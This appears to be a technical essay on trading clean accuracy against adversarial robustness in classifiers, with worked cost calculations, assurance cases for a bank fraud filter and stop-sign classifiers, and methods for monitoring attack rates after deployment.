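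On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the robust network alone and 0.87 points less robust accuracy, an exchange ratio of about 9. With k = 10, the robust network alone would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than about 47% of inputs, so the mixture is the better choice throughout the range from 0.1% to 5%. The mixture needs at least 25% more computation per prediction than the robust network alone, which the company can add to the cost formula as a fixed amount per input.

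Bai and colleagues present *MixedNUTS* as better than an earlier way of mixing the same two networks, which gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy but lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. For a company in the running example, however, the earlier method would be cheaper. Moving from it to *MixedNUTS* adds 2.13 points of natural error and removes 3.08 points of adversarial error, so for k = 10, *MixedNUTS* is cheaper only if the attack rate is above 6.5%. This ignores the cost of training the extra network that the earlier method needs.

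Later work has built the combination into a single system. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies a dual-model approach to networks in which a router sends each input to some of the subnetworks, and concentrates on the subnetworks that are easiest to attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) combines an ordinary final layer, which separates the classes well but is easy to fool, with one that measures distances, which is harder to fool but misses real differences between classes.

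The paper reports that a network with the distance-based layer keeps high accuracy under attack even without adversarial training. That would be remarkable, but there is reason for caution because the combined design includes a step that gives attackers no ordinary gradient to follow, which the paper describes as a significant challenge for standard tests. Several earlier defences looked strong for the same reason until attackers adapted. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem, because treating the standard network as 100% confident also removes its gradient, so they built special attacks to get round it. A company that mixes models needs to test the whole mixture with attacks of this kind.

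### Sending doubtful inputs to people

A classifier can also decline to answer when it isn't sure and send the input to a person, which is called *abstention* or *selective classification*. The model calculates an uncertainty score for each input and refers inputs that score above a threshold. This is a promising defence against attacks within a small perturbation budget, because a reviewer can see that a picture shows a dog without recognising the attack.

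If the model can refer inputs to reviewers, the cost formula must add the price of each review and count only errors on inputs the model didn't refer. Suppose a review costs 30 cents, reviewers are always right, and the robust model refers 20% of ordinary inputs and 40% of attacked ones. Its errors fall from 18% to 6% of all ordinary inputs and from 49% to 19% of all attacked ones. The average cost per input then falls from 18.5 to 12.2 cents at an attack rate of 0.1%, and from 41.6 to 21.5 cents at 5%.

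Most of the saving at the high attack rate disappears if attackers can produce confident errors. If the model referred 20% of attacked inputs but none of the ones it got wrong, the cost at 5% would be 36 cents. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that adversarial training can make this problem worse. They scored many training methods by the share of all inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible acceptance rates, so a lower score is better. Several methods that improved robust accuracy had worse scores because they made the model more often confident in its mistakes. A company that plans to use reviewers should compare the models with referral switched on, because the ranking by robust accuracy alone may be wrong.

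Sournac and colleagues propose a training method in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability, and is uncertain when it has little evidence for any class. During training, an attacker tries to distort the evidence as much as possible, not only to change the answer, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable. They report that this improves both robust accuracy and referral. They also prove that if an attack changes the logarithm of each class's score by at most 0.1, no class probability changes by more than about 22%. The proof doesn't show that training limits the score changes in this way for any particular image.

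Referral may also deter real attackers, since a fraudulent payment that is referred usually fails. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses two-class decisions in which people manipulate their own inputs. Its main result about abstention applies when manipulation is expensive but not prohibitively so. An attacker with very low costs could instead send so many doubtful inputs that the reviewers can't keep up.

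In the oilfield study, adding an analyst lowered the average cost per case from 3.74 to 3.18 units when all causes were equally common, and also waiting six hours lowered it to 2.56. But the policy without the wait sent 55% of the abnormal cases to review, and a company would have to pay for all those reviews. The analysts also saw only cases that raised an alarm, and an attacker who understood the wells' physics and kept the readings consistent with it set off the alarm only 45% of the time.

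Abstention can also be unfair. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a model may refer some groups far more often than others, and that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to delay people it would rather not serve. If a referral makes a customer wait three days for a loan, the price of the review doesn't include the harm from that delay. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when busy. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, therefore treats human review as part of the system under test, and judges the whole system by its reliability, cost and how much human oversight it needs.

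### Reducing the attacks instead

All the options so far take the attack rate as given. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should first try to lower it with measures outside the model. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the service, limit how many queries each account can send, or add hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to satisfy. It can also look for customers who behave oddly, such as a user who seems to live in France but asks a translation service for many language pairs, none including French.

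The cost of such a control enters the formula the same way as the price of training. Suppose the control stops half of all attacks and costs 2 cents per input, including the business lost from honest users who find it annoying. The table compares it with the other options in the running example. The first two rows follow from the models' error rates, while the last two depend on made-up effects of review and the control.

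| Option | Attack rate 0.1% | Attack rate 1% | Attack rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6.0 cents | 15.0 cents | 54.8 cents |
| Robust model | 18.5 cents | 22.7 cents | 41.6 cents |
| Robust model with review | 12.2 cents | 13.9 cents | 21.5 cents |
| Standard model with control | 7.5 cents | 12.0 cents | 31.8 cents |

The standard model with the control is cheaper than the robust model without it across the whole range, unless the control costs more than about 12 cents per input. This is because the control and the robust model each stop about half of the attacks, but the robust model makes 13 more errors on every 100 ordinary inputs. If the company already has the control, it should compare the models using the attack rate that remains. With half the attacks gone, the robust model is cheaper only if attackers would have altered at least about 5% of inputs without the control.

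The weak point is the assumption that these measures halve the attack rate. Raff and colleagues expect them to lower it but don't measure by how much, and a company may have little evidence before it tries one. Rate limits are the easiest to reason about. The two phishing teams mentioned earlier needed 320 and 608 queries to get past a detector, so with a limit of 100 queries per account they would have needed four and seven accounts. Requiring a different verified credit card for each account may be enough to deter a small operator, but a criminal group with a thousand stolen cards would hardly be affected.

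Raff and colleagues also suggest retraining the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks designed for the old version stop working. It is doubtful that this would be enough on its own. Most phishing campaigns are over within three days, so a quarterly change would miss nearly all of them. An attack may also survive the change. Mądry and colleagues designed attacks on a separately trained copy of their undefended network, and those attacks still worked on the original. Raff and colleagues do say the model has to change in a non-trivial way, which probably means using different data or a different design and so costs more than a routine update.

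Some controls almost completely remove the classifier's exposure to attack. In the Chinese tax fraud case, Raff and colleagues suggest that people should have had to register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key, so that a fake face would not have been enough. For a system that recognises speakers by voice, they suggest accepting calls only from phones the customer has registered. These measures also work against impersonation, deletion and other attacks that a model trained at 8/255 does little to stop.

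Other companies can't control access. An antivirus company sells its product to anyone, including people who want to take it apart, so Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of its few workable defences. A carmaker can't decide who walks up to a stop sign either. Its best controls are elsewhere in the car, such as a map that shows where the stop signs are, but their drawbacks include the times when the map is out of date.

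## How is the choice justified in an assurance case?

Suppose the bank keeps the standard filter from the running example, which misclassifies 5% of ordinary payments and 100% of altered ones. A year later, an auditor asks why it uses a filter that every tested attack can get past. The bank can justify its choice because attacks are too rare to make the robust filter's extra natural errors worthwhile. That justification depends on test results, an audit, cost estimates and a rule for combining them, each produced by different people. An assurance case sets these out as one argument, so the auditor can see what evidence each step depends on.

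### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw such arguments in *goal structuring notation* (GSN), a kind of diagram with six main elements. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines them as follows:

- A *goal* is a claim.
- A *strategy* explains how several smaller claims together support a larger one.
- A *solution* points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
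- A *context* gives the conditions under which a claim applies.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.
- A *justification* gives the reason for a claim or a strategy.

Arrows lead down from one top claim through smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. A claim may not support itself, even through other claims. A hollow diamond marks a branch that is not yet worked out.

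SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A diagram can have a test report under every claim and still be wrong, so reviewers need to look for defeaters, the stated reasons why a claim or a step might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them into three types by what they attack. Suppose the bank claims that fraudsters alter at most 0.06% of its payments, because an audit found no altered ones. A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim, for example with a police report about a gang that altered 1% of the bank's payments last month. An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence, perhaps because the reviewers skipped half of the sample. An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from it to the claim. The audit may have been careful but covered only August, when fraudsters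 were quiet. (According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), GSN's own extension for such challenges has only the rebutting and undercutting types.)

Reviewers draw a challenge as a dashed arrow and put a cross through anything it defeats. SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge sound evidence when the problem is the conclusion drawn from it. For example, if the bank repeated its August audit more carefully, it would learn nothing about December.

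*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes two outcomes for a defeater. Whoever writes the case either refutes it, or sustains it and has to change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until every defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt. Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, a finished case also lists the answered defeaters.

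### An argument for the bank's filter

The bank compares three filters. The third, a restricted filter, ignores every feature a fraudster can change. Its natural error rate is 12%, in line with the seven points of accuracy that Kireev and colleagues lost when they removed such features from a classifier for payment data. Altering a payment doesn't change this filter's decision, so its adversarial error rate is also 12%. The figures below for the bank's tests, audit and losses are made up.

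The top of the argument looks like this:

- **Goal:** The standard filter's operating point is acceptable for screening the bank's card payments until 31 March 2027.
- **Context:** The bank screens 50 million payments a year. Fraudsters can change the amount, the hour, the shop and the device, but not the cardholder's past purchases.
- **Assumption:** Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments within 60 days.
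- **Strategy:** Show that the comparison was fair, that its inputs are well supported, that the filter stays within a safety limit and that no other option is clearly better.
- **Justification:** With 50 million payments a year, the average cost matters most, as long as no group of customers suffers serious harm.

Five claims support the goal.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
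| The bank measured the filters fairly | All filters faced the same 10,000 ordinary and 2,000 altered payments | Real fraudsters may do worse against the robust filter than the testers did | Answered |
| Attackers alter at most 0.06% of payments | A random audit of 12,000 payments found no attacks | Fraudsters may alter more payments once they notice the standard filter | Accepted as a residual doubt |
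| An adversarial error costs 50 to 250 times as much as a natural one | Loss records and a sorted sample of errors | The loss records leave out harm to cardholders | Answered |
| The filter blocks at most 1% of ordinary payments at pharmacies and hospitals | It blocked 30 of 5,000 in a test | The test covered only large chains | Sustained, and the bank changed the system |
| No available option is clearly better | Expected costs of all three filters | The restricted filter is cheaper in part of the range | Answered |

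**Fair measurement.** If real fraudsters succeed less often against the robust filter than the testers did, the bank has underrated the filter. The bank can address this without another test by assuming the best case for the robust filter, an adversarial error rate of 18%. The rate is unlikely to be lower, because the filter gets 18% of ordinary payments wrong. The exchange ratio would then be 13/82, or 0.16, instead of 0.255. With the highest cost ratio in the range (k = 250), the two filters would break even at an attack rate of 0.063%. That is just above the bank's upper limit of 0.06%, so the standard filter still costs less.

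**Attack rate.** The bank's testers planted 200 altered payments in the audit, and the reviewers recognised 100. Allowing for chance, the true recognition rate could be as low as 43%. The 3/n rule for audits then gives an upper limit on the attack rate of 3/(0.43 × 12,000), or 0.058%. The testers could plant only the kinds of attack they knew about, which weakens this estimate.

The audit also can't predict what fraudsters will do once they notice that altered payments always get through. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and fraudsters alter all of them, the attack rate will reach 0.1%. At a natural error cost of $1 and k = 250, the standard filter's errors would then cost 30 cents per payment and the restricted filter's 15 cents, a difference of $7.5 million a year. At the bank's best estimates, an attack rate of 0.01% and k = 100, the standard filter is cheaper by 6.1 cents per payment,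 or $3.1 million a year. If these were the only two possibilities, the standard filter would be the better choice as long as the first was less than 29% likely. No test can settle that likelihood in advance, so the bank accepts the uncertainty, and the record has to show who accepted it.

The bank's own losses give a cost ratio of 50 to 200. Adding $50 for the cardholder's lost time and any money she doesn't recover raises the top of the range to 250, which the calculations above already use. The ratio leaves out the time honest customers lose when the filter blocks their payments. Counting that time would raise the cost of a natural error and lower k, which favours the standard filter, so leaving it out doesn't weaken the argument.

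A blocked pharmacy payment can leave a patient without medicine. The filter blocked 30 of 5,000 pharmacy payments, or 0.6%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.81%. That meets the 1% safety limit, but only for large chains. At independent pharmacies the filter blocked 12 of 1,500 payments, or 0.8%. With so few payments, the upper confidence limit is 1.3%, so the bank can't show that the filter meets the safety limit there. The bank therefore lets cardholders release a blocked pharmacy payment by confirming it on their phones. Fraudsters may now try to make their payments look like pharmacy purchases, so the change needs its own defeater.

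The bank calls an option clearly better only if it is cheaper over the whole range of attack rates and cost ratios. The restricted filter is cheaper when both are high. At a cost ratio of k = 250, it is cheaper if the attack rate is above 0.032%, but at k = 100 the rate must be above 0.08%, which is outside the range. With no attacks, the restricted filter costs 12 cents per payment, compared with 5 cents for the standard filter.

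When the bank answered the defeater about fair measurement, it assumed that the attack rate would stay below 0.06%. The defeater about fraudsters' responses gives reason to doubt this assumption. Reviewers who consider defeaters one at a time will miss such combinations, so they should also ask what happens if two are true at once.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 items to record, including who raised the defeater and how, which version of the system it concerns, why the team took it seriously or dismissed it, what risk remains after the response, and what should prompt another look. They also recommend keeping the arguments that reviewers rejected, so that later reviewers don't have to repeat them. So far they have tried the form on two systems and have not studied how well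 other teams use it.

### Why the lowest expected cost may not be enough

Suppose a carmaker finds that its robust sign classifier has a lower expected cost than the standard one because attacks are common. In tests without attacks, the standard classifier misses 0.1% of stop signs and the robust one misses 0.3%. If the car's safety analysis allows at most 0.2%, the carmaker can't use the robust one, however much it would lower the expected cost. The limit matters because expected cost adds up everyone's gains and losses, so small savings for millions of people can outweigh a serious risk to a few.

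The UK's Health and Safety Executive set out widely used risk limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP.

If a driver passes 1,000 stop signs a year and one missed sign in 100,000 leads to her death, the standard classifier exposes her to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. That is in the middle band, so the carmaker has to meet the limit and also show that it has taken every reasonably practicable step to lower the risk.

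The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 English court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is in *gross disproportion* to the risk it would remove. Suppose that storing the positions of stop signs on a map would prevent five deaths a year among a million drivers and cost $40 million a year. If the carmaker values a prevented death at $3 million, the benefit is $15 million, and the map would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The law does not set a number for gross disproportion, though safety engineers often use multiples of up to about ten. The map's cost is 2.7 times its benefit, so the carmaker has to add it if the multiple is three or ten.

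The same test would support the robust classifier for the carmaker only if that classifier reduced the overall risk, because the test compares money with a reduction in risk. Natural errors on stop signs are also a risk. With a million drivers, the robust classifier's extra misses would cause 20 more deaths a year, so it would have to prevent more than 20 deaths a year from attacks to count as a safety measure, whatever multiple the test used.

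Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use both ideas in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They argue in one branch of their assurance case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and in the other that a learned component meets a numerical target. They need the ALARP branch because some targets are easy to meet. A warning that catches half of an operator's mistakes is better than no warning, but a developer who could make it catch more at little extra expense should do so.

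Their example for the numerical branch is a stop-sign classifier whose rate of unflagged misses has to be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, it may miss at most 148. That assumes the car only ever meets the kind of sign it was tested on. For the other signs, such as foreign ones, they assume that the classifier always fails:

failure rate ≤ tested failure rate × (1 − share of untested kinds) + share of untested kinds

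If 0.05% of signs are of untested kinds, the tested failure rate has to be below 0.15%, so the classifier may miss only about 105 of the 100,000 images.

A company could treat attacks in the same way, as inputs on which the classifier always fails. At the attack rate of 0.000003% estimated earlier for stickered signs, this would make almost no difference to the carmaker. At 0.06%, the upper limit for the bank's attack rate, attacks alone would use up almost a third of a 0.2% failure limit. Counting attacks matters most where natural and adversarial errors do the same harm, because a limit on natural errors alone would leave out part of the risk. The bank's pharmacy limit doesn't have that problem, since fraudsters gain nothing by getting honest payments blocked.

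### What methods and rules require

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is the closest to a full procedure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into the finished system. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, the method produces 34 pieces of evidence.

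Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as an example. It has to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and the chance of a false detection has to be below 1% per frame. Several trained models meet both requirements. The developers plot the models' missed signs against their false detections, choose a model from the frontier, and record the reason in a development log. This is the same kind of decision as the bank's, except that both kinds of error are natural.

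Their example also has a budget called epsilon, but it measures fog. The developers increase the fog until the detector no longer meets its accuracy requirement (at 0.5 in their illustration) and compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. A carmaker could do the same for attacks by finding the largest change the classifier can withstand and comparing it with what attackers can do. However, weather records show how thick fog gets, and no such record exists for attackers.

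Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate how likely a classifier is to get an input wrong, counting slightly altered versions of each input and weighting inputs by how often they occur in use. They suggest using existing principles to decide what risk is tolerable, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as the human or conventional system it replaces. Their method also limits the budget (how much an input may be altered), since the altered versions should not fall into another class. But they draw the alterations at random, while an attacker searches for one that causes an error, so the estimate suits sensor noise better than fraud.

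ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out how to argue that an AI system in a car poses no unreasonable risk. By design, it leaves out the details of particular AI methods. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to the same stop-sign detector. Developers have to justify that their safety requirements are reasonable and that the technology they chose can meet them. If the system meets a requirement for only some inputs, they have to report this to the people who design the rest of the car. A developer who gives up robustness for clean accuracy would therefore have to report the weakness if it breaks a safety requirement.

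Even a carefully written limit can be ambiguous. In Hawkins' version, when there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it should correctly report no sign more than 99% of the time, but the literal wording would allow it to detect a sign that isn't there in 98% of frames.

Burton treats the choice between conflicting safety goals as an optimisation problem. Developers set acceptance criteria, collect evidence and repeat the cycle until the argument is convincing. He expects that for many applications they will succeed only by narrowing the conditions under which the system may be used, as the bank might do by excluding a type of payment from its filter.

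Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but general. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) identifies paragraph 5 as an explicit demand for protection from adversarial attacks. That paragraph requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and security that fits the circumstances and the risks. A provider could therefore argue that a low attack rate justifies only a small loss of accuracy, but it would need evidence for that rate.

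As of October 2026, high-risk systems did not yet have to comply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as scoring loan applicants, and the 2028 date to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The list excludes fraud detection, and cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the bank's filter or the carmaker's classifier.

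Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues draw GSN arguments for systems built on language models and leave some counter-claims unrefuted, such as the possibility that attackers can approximately reconstruct the model. They expect some attacks to succeed, so they judge a case by how well the system handles them. They leave open whether wrongly refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Such a refusal is a natural error, so their arguments cover only the attack side of the trade-off.

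None of these documents explains how to choose the perturbation budget, the regularization strength or the operating point. The NIST taxonomy of attacks (2025) leaves that decision to the organisation, as the first section described. A company can therefore follow all of them and still have no reason for using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### A one-page decision record

The full assurance case may run to hundreds of pages, and most people who need to know about the decision will never read it. A one-page summary is enough for them. The bank's could look like this:

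| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the standard filter for all card payments, about 50 million a year |
| Options (natural / adversarial error) | Standard (5% / 100%), robust (18% / 49%), restricted (12% / 12%) |
| Data | Test on 10,000 ordinary and 2,000 altered payments; audit of 12,000 payments; pharmacy tests on 5,000 and 1,500 payments; one year of loss records |
| Ranges | Attack rate 0 to 0.06%, best estimate 0.01%; cost ratio 50 to 250, best estimate 100 |
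| Rule | Lowest expected cost at the best estimates, among filters that meet the pharmacy limit |
| Residual doubt | Fraudsters may respond to the filter, which could cost $7.5 million a year |
| Dissent | The head of the fraud team prefers the restricted filter, because she thinks the attack rate is as likely as not to reach 0.1% within a year |
| Owner | The chief risk officer, by name |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

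The rule belongs in the record because different rules can lead to different choices from the same data. If the bank had minimized worst-case cost, it would have chosen the restricted filter, which costs 13.8 cents per payment at the top of both ranges, compared with 20.0 cents for the standard filter.

The dissent shows that the disagreement is about the chance of the bad outcome. The head of the fraud team accepts the tests and the costs, but she puts that chance at 50%, well above the 29% at which the choice changes. The chief risk officer may think it is 10%. If her dissent had been recorded only as "concerns", nobody could later check who was right.

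The owner should be one person, because if a committee accepts a doubt, its members may not feel responsible for it. The expiry date requires somebody to renew the decision. Without that date, the bank would keep the filter by default, long after its payments had stopped resembling those in the audit.

### Do the numbers invite false confidence?

Some engineers object to putting any numbers in such arguments. An attack rate of "at most 0.06%" depends on what the testers count as an attack, even though it looks like a measurement. Engineers who use the feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434 avoid this problem by not stating a rate. Gohar and colleagues warn that teams that don't document how they handled defeaters can game audits and project false confidence. Numbers make this easier, because a team can adjust a range until it supports the model they prefer.

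The stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues shows how a high confidence level can mislead. The 99.99% accounts only for sampling error and assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the labellers overlooked 100 badly obscured stop signs that the classifier also misses. The classifier passes the test with 148 recorded misses, but it actually missed 248 of 100,100 signs, or 0.25%, which is above the limit. Kläs and colleagues propose adjusting the calculation for label errors, but this requires an estimate of how common those errors are.

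One reply is that a numerical claim can be shown to be wrong. If the bank's next audit finds 20 attacks among 12,000 payments, or about 0.17%, that would disprove the claim that the attack rate is at most 0.06%, but not a claim that the rate is "low".

The bank can make gaming harder by fixing the rule, the ranges and the safety limit before anyone sees the test results, and by asking someone with no stake in the choice to look for defeaters.

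These replies don't address defeaters that nobody has thought of. If the bank is 90% sure of each of its five claims, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%, even though nearly every row in the table has an answer. The chief risk officer should therefore ask how much the bank would lose if the argument were wrong, and whether it could switch filters before losing that much.

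## When should the choice be reopened?

The bank's decision record expires on 31 March 2027, but any figure in it could change sooner. The table uses the break-even rule to show which changes matter in the running example, starting from an attack rate of 0.5% and a cost ratio of k = 10.

| Event | Input that changes | Break-even attack rate | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.5% | Standard |
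| A new attack raises the robust model's adversarial error rate from 49% to 70% | Exchange ratio | 4.2% | Standard |
| Others copy a successful attack, and the attack rate rises to 3% | Attack rate | 2.5% | Robust |
| The company puts the classifier to a use where k is 100 | Cost ratio | 0.25% | Robust |
| Better training cuts the robust model's natural error rate from 18% to 10% | Exchange ratio | 1.0% | Standard |
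| The company updates the model | All error rates | Unknown until retested | Unknown |

A new attack on the robust model strengthens the case for the standard model, which already fails on every attacked input. Putting a classifier to a new use often changes several factors in the choice at once. Raff and colleagues note that attackers are less likely to target an internal model than a customer-facing fraud model. If a company puts an internal classifier on its public website, both the attack rate and k may rise.

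A routine update can change the operating point without anyone intending it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* simulates updates among seven robust CIFAR-10 networks. In one, natural error fell from 14.66% to 12.89% and adversarial error from 41.55% to 40.65%. Even so, on 6.3% of the test images, the new network failed under attack where the old one had not. Fine-tuning the new network with a method designed to prevent new natural errors cut natural error to 6.77% but raised adversarial error to 66.10%, a rise that a company tracking only clean accuracy would have missed.

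The company can't limit its retest to inputs on which the old model had low confidence either. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), an update can cause errors on inputs that the old model classified correctly with high confidence.

### Turning the break-even rate into an alarm

Suppose the company audits 1,000 random inputs a month. It expects to find five attacks at the usual attack rate of 0.5% and 25 at the break-even rate of 2.5%. It should not wait for 25 attacks before reopening the choice, because even at the break-even rate, the count would fall below 25 by chance in almost half of all months.

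The company can set its threshold at the smallest monthly count of confirmed attacks that would rarely occur at the usual attack rate. At an attack rate of 0.5%, 12 or more confirmed attacks would occur in about 0.5% of months, or roughly once in 15 years, but at 2.5% they would occur in over 99% of months. So the company reopens the decision when it confirms 12 or more attacks in a month.

The choice can be reopened without switching models. Twelve attacks in 1,000 inputs suggest an attack rate between about 0.6% and 2.1%, and the standard model is still the better choice throughout that range. The sensible next step is a larger audit. Auditing 5,000 more inputs would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points if the rate is near 2.5%.

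The alarm quickly becomes less likely to go off as reviewers miss more attacks. The middle column below shows how often it would go off at the break-even rate if the company kept the threshold of 12. The last two columns show what happens if the company knows how many attacks its reviewers miss and lowers the threshold, while keeping false alarms to fewer than 0.6% of months.

| Share of attacks recognised | Detection with a threshold of 12 | Adjusted threshold | Detection with the adjusted threshold |
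|---|---|---|---|
| All | over 99% | 12 | over 99% |
| Half | 59% | 8 | 93% |
| One in five | 0.5% | 5 | 56% |

If reviewers recognise only one attack in five, they find about five a month at the break-even rate, which is as many as the company expected to find at the usual rate. The company should therefore keep planting known attacks in the audit, as the bank did, and add new kinds as they appear.

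Detecting a change in the rate of rare attacks takes a much larger audit. The bank's best estimate of its attack rate is 0.01%, and when k = 100, the restricted filter becomes cheaper at a rate of 0.08%. Its reviewers recognise about half of all altered payments. If they audited 1,000 payments a month, they would have a one in three chance of finding any altered payments at the break-even rate. If they audited 12,000 a month, an alarm set to go off when they found four altered payments would do so in about 71% of months at the break-even rate and 0.3% of months at the usual rate.

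Disputed payments are a cheaper source of evidence about attacks. Because the standard filter lets every altered payment through, successful frauds should eventually appear among cardholders' complaints. Investigators could check a random sample of the disputed payments for alterations, though complaints can take up to 60 days to arrive.

### Natural errors and costs in use

The same monthly audit measures natural errors. In 1,000 inputs, a natural error rate of 5% produces about 50 errors and 8% about 80, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But the break-even rate depends on the difference between two models' errors, and the company sees live errors only from the model it has deployed. It can run the other in *shadow mode*, processing real inputs without anyone acting on the outputs.

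An average can hide poor performance in some conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) split an object detector's results on a public set of driving images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people in the images overall and 65% on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people.

The method gives each situation its own estimate and uncertainty. If the system assigns an 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, it counts an error as 0.8 errors in the first and 0.2 in the second. The estimated detection rate in fog is 25%, but there are so few cases that the starting assumption can move it between 22% and 28%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since several of the 22 people may come from the same image. The method also depends on recognising the situation correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled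 clear-day results as fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved.

A carmaker's robust sign classifier might make most of its additional natural errors in fog. A change of season could then shift the exchange ratio even if both models stayed the same.

Costs also need to be checked against the forecast. The marketplace expected most of the cost of its new errors to come from losing a few good sellers. These errors affected about one photograph in 1,000, so a monthly audit would include only about one. The marketplace would learn more by asking departing sellers why they left and checking whether the classifier had rejected their photographs.

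### Tying claims to measurements

In a *dynamic assurance case*, measurements taken while the system is in use update the claims or the confidence in them. The usual tool is the *safety performance indicator*. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

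Indicators can check assumptions as well, as *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) notes. The bank could use these:

| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Reopen the decision if |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers alter at most 0.06% of payments | Monthly audit of 12,000 payments | Reviewers confirm four or more attacks |
| An adversarial error costs 50 to 250 times as much as a natural one | Quarterly loss records | The ratio leaves that range |
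| The filter blocks at most 1% of ordinary pharmacy payments | Monthly sample of 5,000 | It blocks more than 50 |
| Cardholders dispute fraud within 60 days | Dates of disputes | More than 5% arrive later |

Ratiu and colleagues distinguish *lagging* indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from *leading* indicators, which give warning beforehand. The bank's losses are a lagging indicator. A leading indicator might be the number of accounts that repeatedly submit the same payment with small changes, since their owners may be testing the filter. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough.

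A claim can be false even when no indicator has crossed its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest meta-indicators, which check whether the other indicators work. For example, if the bank's losses from altered payments rise while the audit finds nothing unusual, reviewers are probably missing a new kind of attack.

Some claims become less reliable as time passes. For their stop-sign classifier, Kläs and colleagues let the estimated share of untested kinds of sign grow as countries update their signs and cars cross borders. A carmaker could set its decision to expire on the date when it expects the tested failure rate plus that share to reach the limit.

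Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose several layers of defences for applications built on language models, with another layer above them for tracking new attacks and managing the defences over time. This top layer is built from assurance cases, and developers update the claims and defeaters in these cases as new attacks appear. The researchers note that if developers keep training the model on new data, the earlier evidence about its defences is no longer enough.

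### Trials on learned components

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used a driving simulator to test live confidence updates for a neural network that detects traffic cones. The network had found 95.66% of cones in earlier tests. During the simulated drives, a monitor counted a violation whenever the network missed at least half of the nearby cones in a video frame. Every ten frames, the method updated confidence in the claim about the network's performance. Confidence rose gradually over frames without violations and fell at once after a violation. When some cones hid others from the camera, confidence dropped and then recovered slowly.

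The threshold is lenient for such a strong claim. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so the method would count each frame in the network's favour. The monitor also got the position of every cone from the simulator. A real car would need another source, such as later human labelling.

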